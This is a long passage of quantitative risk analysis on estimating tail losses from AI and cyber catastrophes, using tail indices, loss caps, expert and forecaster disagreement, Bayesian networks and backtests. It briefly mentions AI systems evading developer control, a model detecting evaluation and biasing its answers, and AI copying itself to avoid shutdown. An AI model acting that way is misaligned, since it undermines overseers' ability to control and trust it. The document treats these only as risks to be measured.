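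Much of the disagreement comes from choices the analyst makes. For the number of accounts affected by malicious attacks, Eling and colleagues got an index of 0.84 with one way of setting the threshold and 1.29 with another. In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022) left out some of the largest reported losses, because these might never have become actual costs. The index varied greatly with how many they left out and which estimator they used. The resulting premiums ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was effectively uninsurable.

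Even the largest losses in these records are small compared with those in the scenarios. The French tail starts at about €10,000. The largest loss in the Peters data is $5 billion, 1/200 of the loss in scenario 7. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined the 103 largest cyber losses from 2015 to 2019, which totaled $18 billion, less than the loss in scenario 4 alone.

The evidence supports taking an index below 1 seriously, but it doesn't justify choosing a single value. An analyst who borrows an index from cyber losses should show results for at least 0.7, 1 and 1.5.

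### Catastrophes with a different cause

Extrapolation works only if the same process produces the largest losses and the smaller ones. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, used the threshold method to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". This requires data on both kinds, so the method can't reveal a kind of event that has never happened.

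*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explains why recorded attacks may differ from those that cause the largest losses. Criminals who want money tend to avoid systems that everyone relies on, because attacking them is difficult and invites retaliation. Attackers who want to do as much harm as possible prefer those systems. Most recorded incidents come from criminals seeking money, so the record contains few of the attacks that matter for the tail.

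Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, state this as a theorem. Suppose that with probability p an attacker who wants to cause harm causes a catastrophe of size M, and that profit-seeking attacks always cause losses smaller than M. The average loss in the worst share p of outcomes is then M, however losses from profit-seeking attacks are distributed. The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that those losses have an upper limit below M, and the paper's numbers are only illustrative. But the result shows how an analyst could have perfect data on profit-seeking attacks and still know nothing about the worst outcomes.

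In the worked example, suppose that scenarios 1 to 5 resemble past events and scenarios 6 and 7 are attacks of a new kind. An analyst who extends the pattern of scenarios 3, 4 and 5 would use a tail index of about 1.2. The analyst would then estimate the annual probability of losing at least $1 trillion at about 0.00014, less than a sixth of the 0.0009 in the table. The fit to the smaller losses would look good, so the analyst would have no reason to doubt the estimate.

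Some evidence points the other way. Cyentia found that most extreme cyber losses began with the same weaknesses as ordinary incidents, such as stolen passwords and known flaws that nobody had fixed. Malavasi and colleagues could not statistically distinguish a model that treated all types of cyber loss together from one that treated them separately, though they attribute this to tails so heavy that differences are hard to detect. But Cyentia also found that state-linked attackers were behind one in five of the extreme events and a large share of the losses. The 2017 NotPetya malware campaign alone caused almost a fifth of the total.

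An analyst should ask how each large scenario would start and spread before using the tail of another loss distribution to estimate its losses. Cyber loss records may be a reasonable guide to the cost of a faulty software update that reaches more companies than usual, but they provide very little information about losses from an AI system that evades its developer's control or from a biological weapon.

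### Limits on the size of a loss

Analysts can avoid an infinite average by cutting off the tail at some maximum or by making it thinner beyond a certain point. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions both methods, and notes that nobody can be certain that real data come from an infinite-mean distribution. The obvious maximum is everything there is to lose. The table below gives expected shortfall over the worst 1% for a power-law tail that starts at $20 billion, assuming that any loss beyond the limit costs exactly the limit:

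| Largest possible loss | Index 1.5 ($ billion) | Index 1 ($ billion) | Index 0.7 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 54 | 98 | 169 |
| $10 trillion | 58 | 144 | 383 |
| $100 trillion | 59 | 190 | 812 |
| $500 trillion | 60 | 223 | 1,344 |
| No limit | 60 | Infinite | Infinite |

The last finite limit, $500 trillion, is roughly the value of all private wealth in the world. Raising the limit from $1 trillion to $500 trillion makes expected shortfall about eight times as high when the index is 0.7, but the limit hardly matters when the index is 1.5. A limit makes an infinite estimate finite, but the result may depend mostly on where the analyst set the limit. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results.

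Estimating a limit from data is risky. Wheatley and colleagues detected a maximum of about 200 million records in their breach data and expected it to grow by half over the next five years. But when they made that estimate, Yahoo had already suffered a breach in 2013 that affected nearly 3 billion accounts, about 15 times the estimated maximum. The public didn't learn its full size until 2017. A physical limit, such as the number of people alive, is much safer than one inferred from the largest events on record.

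Wealth can also be too low a limit on losses, because it measures what people own today and excludes the income they would have earned later. The economic cost of a lasting collapse could therefore exceed it.

### Harms with no agreed price

Some of the worst outcomes are hard to express in dollars. Government agencies put a value on preventing a death when they assess safety rules, around $10 million in the United States. At that value, 50 million deaths would cost $500 trillion, as much as all the private wealth in the world. The death of all 8 billion people would cost 160 times that.

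These sums go well beyond what the price was meant for. Agencies base it on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk, and a society might not put the same value on each life in a disaster that killed most of its members. People agree even less on a price for the permanent loss of democracy, or for human extinction, which would also prevent future generations from being born.

Nagaraj and Lee describe the harm from an AI agent as a vector, a list of separate quantities, instead of a single number. They measure risk by the set of safeguards that would make it acceptable, not by an amount of money to hold in reserve. The simplest way to apply this to a scenario table is to add a second loss column for deaths, with its own exceedance curve and a limit of about 8 billion. A third column could record whether the damage is reversible.

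Separate columns for money and lives don't settle how to weigh one against the other. A government that has to choose between preventing a $1 trillion blackout and preventing a pandemic that kills a million people is still trading money against lives, even if nobody states a price per life. But separate columns let readers apply their own values, and they prevent an analyst's choice of price from determining the tail estimate without readers noticing.

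### Whether to fit a tail at all

An analyst could fit a tail directly to the scenarios. In the seven-scenario table, the annual chance of losing at least $200 billion is 0.0039, and the chance of losing at least $1 trillion is 0.0009. A loss five times as large is about 4.3 times less likely, which implies a tail index of 0.91. If the pattern continues for another fivefold increase, the chance of losing at least $5 trillion is 0.0009 ÷ 4.3, or about 0.0002.

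Treating scenario 7 as the start of this tail, instead of as a single loss of $1 trillion, raises expected shortfall from $177 billion to $407 billion if the largest possible loss is $10 trillion, and to $689 billion if it is $100 trillion.

The main argument for fitting a tail is that leaving it out treats losses beyond the worst scenario as zero, which is almost certainly too low. Fitting a tail at least makes the assumption explicit, and other people can change the tail index and see how the estimate changes. The method also has a good record where its conditions hold. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which uses fitted tails to train AI systems to avoid rare large losses, cites earlier experiments in which fitted tails helped when extreme observations were scarce.

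Those experiments fitted actual observations, whereas the points in a scenario table are experts' guesses. The mathematics behind the generalised Pareto distribution applies to losses drawn from a distribution, so it doesn't justify a curve fitted to two guesses. The result is also sensitive to small changes in those guesses. Tripling the probability of scenario 7 would raise the fitted chance of losing at least $5 trillion from 0.0002 to about 0.0013, and cutting that probability to a third would lower the chance to about 0.00003. The higher estimate is almost 50 times the lower one.

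Gen Re argues the opposite by comparing two urns. The first holds 20 marbles, one of them amber, so anyone can work out a fair bet on drawing it. The second is made of frosted glass, and nobody knows how many of its marbles are amber. Gen Re thinks the largest AI and cyber losses are like the second urn, so it would rather cap them by contract than try to price them. Lloyd's of London already requires the cyber-attack policies sold in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks. Many cyber reinsurance contracts also cap the reinsurer's losses, generally at around three times its premium.

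Carpenter and colleagues see a deeper problem, which is that a probability distribution can only cover events that someone can describe. They still favour quantifying imagined catastrophes, because companies and regulators will have to judge these risks anyway.

How much the far tail matters depends on who is using the estimate. An investor in a catastrophe bond can lose only the collateral, so they need the probability that the bond pays out but not the size of the losses beyond that point. An insurer with firm contract limits is in much the same position. A government has no such limit, and if its estimate omits the tail, readers will probably treat those losses as zero.

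For a government, the better choice is to calculate the fitted tail but keep it out of the headline figure. In the worked example, the team could report an expected shortfall of $177 billion "counting no loss above $1 trillion". Beneath this headline, it could list the $407 billion and $689 billion figures with the tail index and limit used for each. If there is no comparable process whose tail it could use for a harm, the team should leave that harm unquantified and describe in words what the number excludes.

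## Cross-checking the estimate with other methods

A cross-check is useful only if the second method can avoid errors that the first makes. Abken advised banks to compare scenario simulation with ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, whose continuous draws avoid the discretisation error of fixed states. That comparison would not have caught a mistake in the interest-rate data, because both methods used the same data. AI teams face this problem more often, since most ways of repeating an estimate reuse its scenarios, probabilities or experts.

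### What the two estimates share

The table lists five cross-checks, from the least independent to the most:

| Cross-check | What it shares with the first estimate | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the same scenarios | List, probabilities, losses and structure | Arithmetic mistakes, sampling error, some discretisation error |
| Put the same inputs into another model | List, probabilities and losses | Wrong assumptions about how the scenarios combine |
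| Ask new experts about the same list | List | Mistaken probabilities and losses |
| Have a separate team write its own list | Published reports and familiar stories | Missing scenarios |
| Estimate the total directly, without scenarios | General knowledge | Any large error in the total, but not its location |

Recomputing the expected shortfall from the seven-scenario table is a sensible first check, because it takes little work and a mismatch usually means that somebody made a mistake. But it would still give $177 billion however wrong the probability of scenario 7 was.

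A direct estimate of the total is the most independent check and usually the crudest. If it is accurate only to within a factor of ten, it can't detect a threefold error.

A separate list of scenarios may share the first list's bias. Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues said that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of what could happen. Two teams with incomplete lists can therefore agree on a total that is too low.

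Common sources also make agreement more likely without making the estimates more accurate. Suppose that each of n teams estimates a probability with a typical error of a factor of ten, and that a share r of the variance in their errors (on a logarithmic scale) comes from sources they all used. The typical error of their geometric average is then a factor of:

10^√((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

Averaging the estimates of two independent teams (r = 0) reduces the error from a factor of 10 to about 5. If the teams share sources and r is 0.8, the error falls only to about 9, and even averaging ten such teams would reduce it only to about 8. Although their average is less accurate, two teams that share sources would typically agree within a factor of 4, compared with a factor of 26 for two independent teams.

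Two teams that use the same language model to estimate probabilities have something close to one estimate, which is an extreme case of relying on a common source. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the model is the same kind of system as the one whose risk it is estimating. A more capable model might recognise that it is being evaluated and give biased answers.

### Bayesian networks as a second model

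SaferAI models each scenario separately. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, instead propose a Bayesian network to make AI companies' safety thresholds measurable. Microsoft's framework, for instance, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers, which nobody can measure without a further definition. The developer Magic's thresholds are more specific and include a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs for tasks such as finding unknown software flaws.

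A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable, or node, has a set of possible states whose probabilities add up to 1. One node might represent the quality of AI-written malicious code, with "expert-level" as one of its states. An arrow from one node to another means the second node's probabilities depend on the first node's state.

The worked example shows what this adds. Suppose that scenarios 5 and 6 both become 16 times as likely if AI systems can write expert-level malware, and that the team gives this a 20% chance:

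| | If AI has the ability | If it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 5 | 0.02 | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| Scenario 6 | 0.012 | 0.00075 | 0.003 |

The overall probabilities are those in the original table. Now suppose an AI system passes a test that detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. The chance that AI has the ability rises to:

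(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

The network updates the probabilities of both scenarios at once, to about 0.0142 and 0.0085. This raises the 99% VaR from $20 billion to $50 billion and expected shortfall from $177 billion to $264 billion. If the scenarios were listed separately, someone would have to remember that one test result affects two rows.

Building such a network takes a lot of information. The team has to choose the nodes and arrows, give starting probabilities to the nodes with no inputs, and give every other node a set of probabilities for each combination of its inputs' states. A node with five two-state inputs needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one with ten needs them for 1,024.

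When data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose experts estimate that a type of phishing message succeeds 10% of the time, and their opinion is given the weight of 20 observations, 2 of them successes. If 9 of 30 real messages then succeed, the combined estimate is (2 + 9) ÷ (20 + 30) = 22%. As real data accumulate, they count for more relative to the experts' opinion.

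A network can reveal contradictions in a scenario set. If the experts on scenario 5 assumed a 10% chance of expert-level AI malware and those on scenario 6 assumed 40%, the network has a single node for that probability, so the team has to choose one value. The network also shows where a model assumes that its inputs are independent. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related, and according to the workshop paper, most current models ignore all of them.

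Scenarios can reveal different errors in a network. Networks often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out attacks that partly succeed. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. An expert who writes out an attack hour by hour may notice both problems, and will also have to estimate the cost of the damage.

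The two methods are less independent than they look. SaferAI's cyber study already used a Bayesian network within its scenarios, built on the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the structure of their own networks against established models of how attacks unfold. Both methods could therefore miss a disaster that doesn't resemble a known attack.

They also suggest comparing a network's results with those of red-team exercises, in which testers try to make an AI system cause harm. But they list red-team results among the network's inputs, so the comparison tests the network only if the team keeps some of those results out of the inputs.

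The white paper illustrates the approach with phishing and does not propose a definitive threshold, so it has no tail figure to compare with SaferAI's. The best measurements of how much finished models disagree come from insurance.

### Three models of one cyber catastrophe

Insurers license catastrophe models from competing firms, which makes it possible to run several on the same policies. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) did this for the worldwide cyber insurance market, using three leading models and adjusting their settings to make the results comparable. The table gives insured losses in billions of dollars:

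| Model | Global, 1 in 50 years | Global, 1 in 200 years | Asia-Pacific, 1 in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | 24.9 | 45.6 | 8.9 |
| Guidewire Cyence | 9.3 | 24.1 | 2.3 |
| Moody's | 6.7 | 20.1 | 5.1 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

The Cyence and Moody's global figures for a 1-in-200-year loss differ by only 20%, partly because regional differences offset each other. Moody's figure is more than twice Cyence's for Asia-Pacific but lower for North America, so the similar totals are weaker confirmation than they appear.

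The models also differ in the shape of the tail. Fitting a power law to each model's two global figures gives a tail index of 2.3 for CyberCube, 1.5 for Cyence and 1.3 for Moody's. Extended to a 1-in-1,000-year loss, the three curves would give $92 billion, $73 billion and $71 billion, which looks like better agreement. At 1 in 10,000 years they would give $252 billion, $356 billion and $437 billion, so Moody's, which has the lowest losses in the table, would have the highest. Two points are too few to extrapolate reliably, and policy limits would cap the real insured losses. Still, the exercise shows that models can give similar losses at one return period only because their curves cross there.

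Guy Carpenter attributes the gaps mainly to differences in how many companies a typical event hits in each model, and partly to differences in how often such events occur. No cyber catastrophe has produced enough claims to settle either question, so the modellers rely heavily on expert judgement. Their views are closest on data theft, which has many precedents, and further apart on cloud provider failures. CyberCube expects a catastrophic cloud failure to cost about as much as a ransomware catastrophe, while Moody's has the lowest estimate of the three.

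The models' estimates have not clearly converged as modelers have gained experience. In an earlier version of the same exercise, estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion (Carrier Management, 2023), so the highest was 2.1 times the lowest. That ratio rose to 2.3 in the later study, while the ratio for the 1-in-50-year loss fell from 4.4 to 3.7.

Part of the reason is that modellers can revise their event lists in opposite directions. According to Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024), Cyence removed some of its most severe events because it wanted its extreme loss estimates to be plausible. In the same round of updates, CyberCube's modelled tail losses rose significantly because it now expected the largest events to hit more companies. In the worked example, deleting scenario 7 would be equivalent to Cyence's decision and would halve expected shortfall.

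That study ran 50,000 insured companies through the three models to find which company characteristics made the models' estimates differ most. Annual revenue had the largest effect, and it mattered even more in the tail than for average losses. Industry and country mattered less in the tail, because a large enough catastrophe hits companies of every kind.

Missing data can also change results substantially. The cyber insurer Coalition cites Gallagher Re's tests of five cyber models after inputs were altered, for example by removing policyholders' names or industries. In some models, the average annual loss or the 1-in-200-year loss changed by between −55% and +35%.

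The error in the models' estimates can be larger than the spread between them, because all the models can omit the same kind of event. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows machines. Companies restored most of the machines within 12 hours, so insured losses were smaller than first feared. But Guy Carpenter says that the models do not properly cover accidents like this. All three models could therefore give the same estimate for malicious attacks and still understate total losses.

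These firms have full-time modelling staff, years of claims records and detailed data on companies, yet their tail estimates still differ by a factor of two to four. AI scenario teams have much less to work with. If two such teams produce estimates within 10% of each other, they should first check whether they used the same sources.

### Forecasters who disagree about AI

Forecasting groups provide a different cross-check, because researchers can ask them for the chance of a catastrophe without giving them a list of scenarios. The largest early comparison was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organisers hoped the two groups would converge, but the groups did not do so in most risk categories.

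Track records don't yet show which group to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term tournament questions resolved by mid-2025.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with two groups, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and had them work together for eight weeks. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians differ by a factor of about 170.

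The Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap is a poor measure of how far apart experts usually are. It is more useful as evidence about why people disagree. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is an unlikely cause. Both groups also expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

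The groups' median probabilities for a wider set of severe harms over the next 1,000 years were 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which matters a great deal when estimating losses for a single year.

The gap between the two groups' probabilities affects a tail estimate far more than anything else does. Suppose an analyst spreads each group's probability evenly over the years to 2100, values the loss from extinction or collapse at $500 trillion (roughly all private wealth) and adds it to the seven-scenario table. Expected shortfall rises from $177 billion to about $950 billion with the sceptics' figure and to about $144 trillion with the other group's. Even with the sceptics' figure, extinction or collapse would be the largest item in the tail.

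The groups' forecasts are much closer for smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed forecasters in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, slightly above the median expert's 62%, while the median member of the public gave it 35%.

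This forecast is a rough top-down check on the seven-scenario table, which implies a 9% chance of a loss above $100 billion over the same period. The two figures could both be right, because the forecast also counts an event that kills 50 people but does little financial damage. If every scenario in the table killed that many people, the table would imply a more than 99% chance of an event that the forecast counts. For a closer comparison, the team would need to add deaths to its table or ask forecasters about the dollar threshold alone.

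The same survey also gives reason to doubt the panel of 272 experts that Saeri and colleagues questioned. The 2026 experts put the chance of the event happening by 2031 at about 15% overall, or one in four if it ever happens. Saeri's panel gave an average of 21.5% to a far worse outcome, harm at the level Saeri's survey calls "catastrophic", from dangerous AI capabilities alone over about the same period. The worse outcome can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. The definitions don't match exactly, and Saeri's figure is a mean rather than a median, but a team that uses either survey should know how much its answer depends on which one it chose.

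Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how fast AI will progress. The median expert in the 2026 survey put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. Two experts who agree on the probabilities for slow and rapid progress could still give very different overall estimates if they disagree about which is more likely.

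The mix of experts on a panel also affects its average estimate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered into two viewpoints, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. A second panel with the same mix as the first will probably produce the same average, and the match will show only that both panels drew on the same two groups.

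### The chance that the model itself is wrong

When an analyst has only one argument for a very low probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may matter more than the risk it calculates. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) makes this point and applies it to claims that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth.

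Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The total is:

(0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

The total is 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the possibility of a flaw. A more precise calculation inside the model would barely change it.

The result depends on the 1 in 100, which a critic could object has no basis. If the chance of disaster with a flawed model were 1 in 10,000, the total would be only 1.1 in a million. Experience sometimes limits this number. For example, after millions of safe flights, a flaw in an airline's safety model can't mean that 1 flight in 100 crashes. Experience with AI can't rule out such a high number, because a decade without a catastrophe would be more likely than not even if the annual chance were 5%.

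Another objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This makes little difference to an estimate of 1 in a million, because a downward correction can remove at most 1 in a million. It matters more for larger estimates. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is only 1%, allowing for the possible flaw lowers the estimate to 14.3%.

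The chance of a flaw is itself a guess. Experts may also have already allowed for it when they chose their probabilities, so analysts should ask them, to avoid counting it twice. But neither problem justifies reporting the model's figure alone, because that treats the chance of a flaw as zero.

The best reply to the argument is a second, independent line of reasoning. If two lines of reasoning each give a risk of 1 in a million and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk is about 1.01 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws in one also affect the other, the total is about 2 in a million. If they share all their flaws, the total is 11 in a million, the same as with only one line of reasoning.

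A 1-in-1,000 chance of error would be far too low for the seven-scenario table. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind scenario 7 is wrong, and the scenario's annual probability would then be 0.005, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00131. This raises expected shortfall from $177 billion to $217 billion.

### Acting on a disagreement

The teams should check that their estimates measure the same thing before trying to explain a gap between them. Guy Carpenter reported in September 2025 that one version of the Cyence model estimates the 1-in-100-year loss for US cyber insurers at 174% of premiums, with 105 percentage points from a single catastrophe and 69 from ordinary claims. Two analysts could correctly quote 174% and 105% from this model if only one of them included ordinary claims.

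If the definitions match, the teams can swap inputs one at a time. Suppose team B gives scenario 7 twice the probability and twice the loss that team A does, and they agree on everything else:

| Inputs for scenario 7 | Expected shortfall ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Team A's probability and loss | 177 |
| Team B's probability, team A's loss | 265 |
| Team A's probability, team B's loss | 267 |
| Team B's probability and loss | 445 |

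Each change alone accounts for about a third of the gap, and the remaining third appears only when both are made together. Swapping the inputs in only one order would make the second change look about twice as important as the first.

Once the teams know which input matters, they can look for evidence about it, but that evidence may not arrive in time. The 2023 forecasting groups searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

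When a disagreement remains, the teams should publish both results and the input that accounts for the difference, instead of averaging them. The average of the three cyber models' 1-in-200-year losses is about $30 billion, which isn't close to any of the three and hides that one is more than twice as high as another. For the two forecasting groups, the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric average is about 1.5%. The first is more than six times the second, and neither matches the typical forecast in either group.

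If a decision requires one number, it is better to average the teams' probabilities and then calculate the tail figure than to average their tail figures. Suppose one team gives scenario 7 a probability of 0.0009 and another gives it 0.0027, so that their VaRs are $20 billion and $50 billion. The average of the VaRs is $35 billion, but the VaR calculated from the average probability, 0.0018, is $20 billion. Expected shortfall is about $265 billion with either method.

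Weather forecasters weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI risk, but it requires a record of outcomes, which AI catastrophe models don't have. Equal weights are no more neutral, because three models built on the same data would together get three times the weight of one built on something else.

The teams may still agree on what to do. Jackson and colleagues argue that models with very different totals can be useful if they rank safeguards in the same order. In the table above, halving the loss from scenario 7 would cut team A's expected shortfall by $45 billion and team B's by $180 billion, while halving the loss from scenario 6 would cut each by $30 billion. If the safeguards cost the same, a government could choose the one for scenario 7 without deciding which team is right, though an insurer pricing the same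 risk would still have to decide.

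## Validating the estimate against events

One more year without an AI catastrophe provides almost no evidence about a scenario with an annual probability of 0.0009. Analysts can still test parts of a scenario set against events, because most disasters begin with steps that happen far more often than the disasters themselves. Other fields have tested their estimates against both disasters and these earlier steps, and their records show how long a bad tail estimate can go uncorrected.

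### What quiet years show

If the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 200, the chance of five years without one is 0.995⁵, or 97.5%. If the annual risk is 1 in 20, the chance is still 77%. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44% after five years without a catastrophe.

The same arithmetic gives the highest annual risk that a quiet record allows at 95% confidence. For n years without an event, it is:

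1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual probability of one is about 45%. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 years without a catastrophe, and getting it below the probability of scenario 7 would take about 3,300. AI systems would also have to stay the same throughout for these limits to hold.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence about the risk than five years without one. The chance of at least one in five years is 2.5% at the lower risk and 23% at the higher one, so a single event would raise the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 90%. One event could therefore be enough to discredit a low estimate quickly, while confirming a low estimate from experience would take longer than a lifetime.

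### Backtests at banks

Banks have far more data. Under rules that took effect in the United States in 1998, a bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with its actual result on each of the last 250 trading days and counts the days when the loss exceeded the VaR, called "exceptions". Regulators accept a model with four or fewer exceptions, which is in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank's capital requirement rises, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the bank must also improve its risk management.

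An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each result:

| True chance of an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have stays in the green zone in 44% of years. A model with three times as many as it should have usually leaves the green zone, but reaches the red zone only about once in five years.

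Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, used simulations to study three statistical tests of VaR, including one based on the number of exceptions. He found that the tests can have low power, meaning they often fail to reject an inaccurate model. Counting exceptions also ignores their timing, so a model can pass even if all its exceptions occur in the same fortnight. Lopez proposed scoring a bank's probability forecasts instead, but this method was no better at telling good models from bad ones.

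These tests had 250 observations a year, but a team that estimates the annual 99% VaR for AI losses gets only one a year, so it would not have 250 until the 2270s.

### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about one accident. Three major accidents have occurred, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 8%.

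The rate depends on what people count and when they calculate it. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five rather than three, and some lists add partial melts in early designs. Just after Fukushima, the three accidents gave a rate of about 1 in 4,800 reactor-years, but 15 years without another have lowered it to about 1 in 6,700. A rate calculated straight after an accident will tend to be too high.

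Defenders of the study reply that it covered American reactors, whereas Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no American utility used. American reactors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's rate implies a 22% chance of at least one in that time. Its scenarios also matched events better than its critics expected, since it had identified small leaks combined with operator errors as a major danger, which is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island. The defence is weaker for Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled the cooling systems, because the study had concluded that floods and earthquakes added little to the risk.

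In 1978, before any of these accidents, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reached a similar conclusion. It could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty.

### The Space Shuttle

After the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers said about 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000, he wrote in an appendix to the official inquiry's report. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

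NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is 39% if the risk of loss per flight is 1 in 100, but about one in a million if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers could have pointed to 24 successful shuttle flights. But in 2011, NASA's safety analysts estimated that the risk had been around 1 in 10 on the early flights and had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. Even at 1 in 10, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 8%, and at 1 in 100 it was 79%. A solid-fuel booster destroyed Challenger, and the record of other solid-fuel rockets was a better guide to the risk. Feynman cited a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 24.

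People who favour scenario analysis argue that this case supports them, because the managers' figure didn't come from a scenario analysis. A contractor that carried out a full one in 1995 estimated about 1 in 145, which is far closer to the record, though probably still too optimistic for the shuttle of 1995 if the 2011 review is right. Scenario analysis also found weak points. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat and warned of damage from insulation falling off the fuel tank. Falling insulation destroyed Columbia in 2003, although it hit a panel on the edge of the wing rather than the tiles.

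### Banks' 1-in-1,000-year losses

From 2004, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let large banks use their own models to calculate capital for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and similar events. The models had to estimate a one-year 99.9% VaR. Banks combined data on their own and other banks' losses with scenarios written by their staff and measures of their business conditions. A bank's own loss records could be as short as five years.

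Nobody could test the estimate against actual losses, because exceptions (losses larger than the estimate) are too rare. A bank with a correct model has a 99% chance of going ten years without an exception. If the true chance of an exception is ten times higher, the bank still has a 90% chance of a clean record.

Pooling banks would help only if their losses were independent. After the financial crisis, many of them paid penalties at the same time for the same kinds of conduct, such as mis-selling mortgage securities. Boston Consulting Group estimated that banks worldwide paid about $321 billion in penalties between 2008 and 2016.

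The Basel Committee decided in 2017 to replace the models because it considered them too complex and too varied from bank to bank to compare, not because they had failed a test. The new formula sets capital at 12% to 18% of a measure of the bank's income and adjusts that amount for the bank's average losses over the past ten years.

*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach for operational risk?* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) argued that the Basel Committee should standardise the models rather than replace them with a formula, because the formula responds poorly to risk and can make capital requirements unstable. This is partly right, since a formula based on income and past losses can't account for a new kind of loss. But an outsider can easily recalculate the formula's result, which was not true of the models' 99.9% estimates.

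### What can be tested for AI

AI analysts can't test a tail estimate against events, but they can test many of the numbers behind it. The easiest to test are the rates of frequent events. The most likely values in SaferAI's baseline ransomware model imply about 128 successful attacks a year on small companies. Chance alone would usually move that count by about 11, so a single year of good data would reveal a true rate twice as high. But good data is hard to get because many victims never report an attack. If half of them don't, 256 attacks would produce only 128 reports, and the model would wrongly appear to be accurate.

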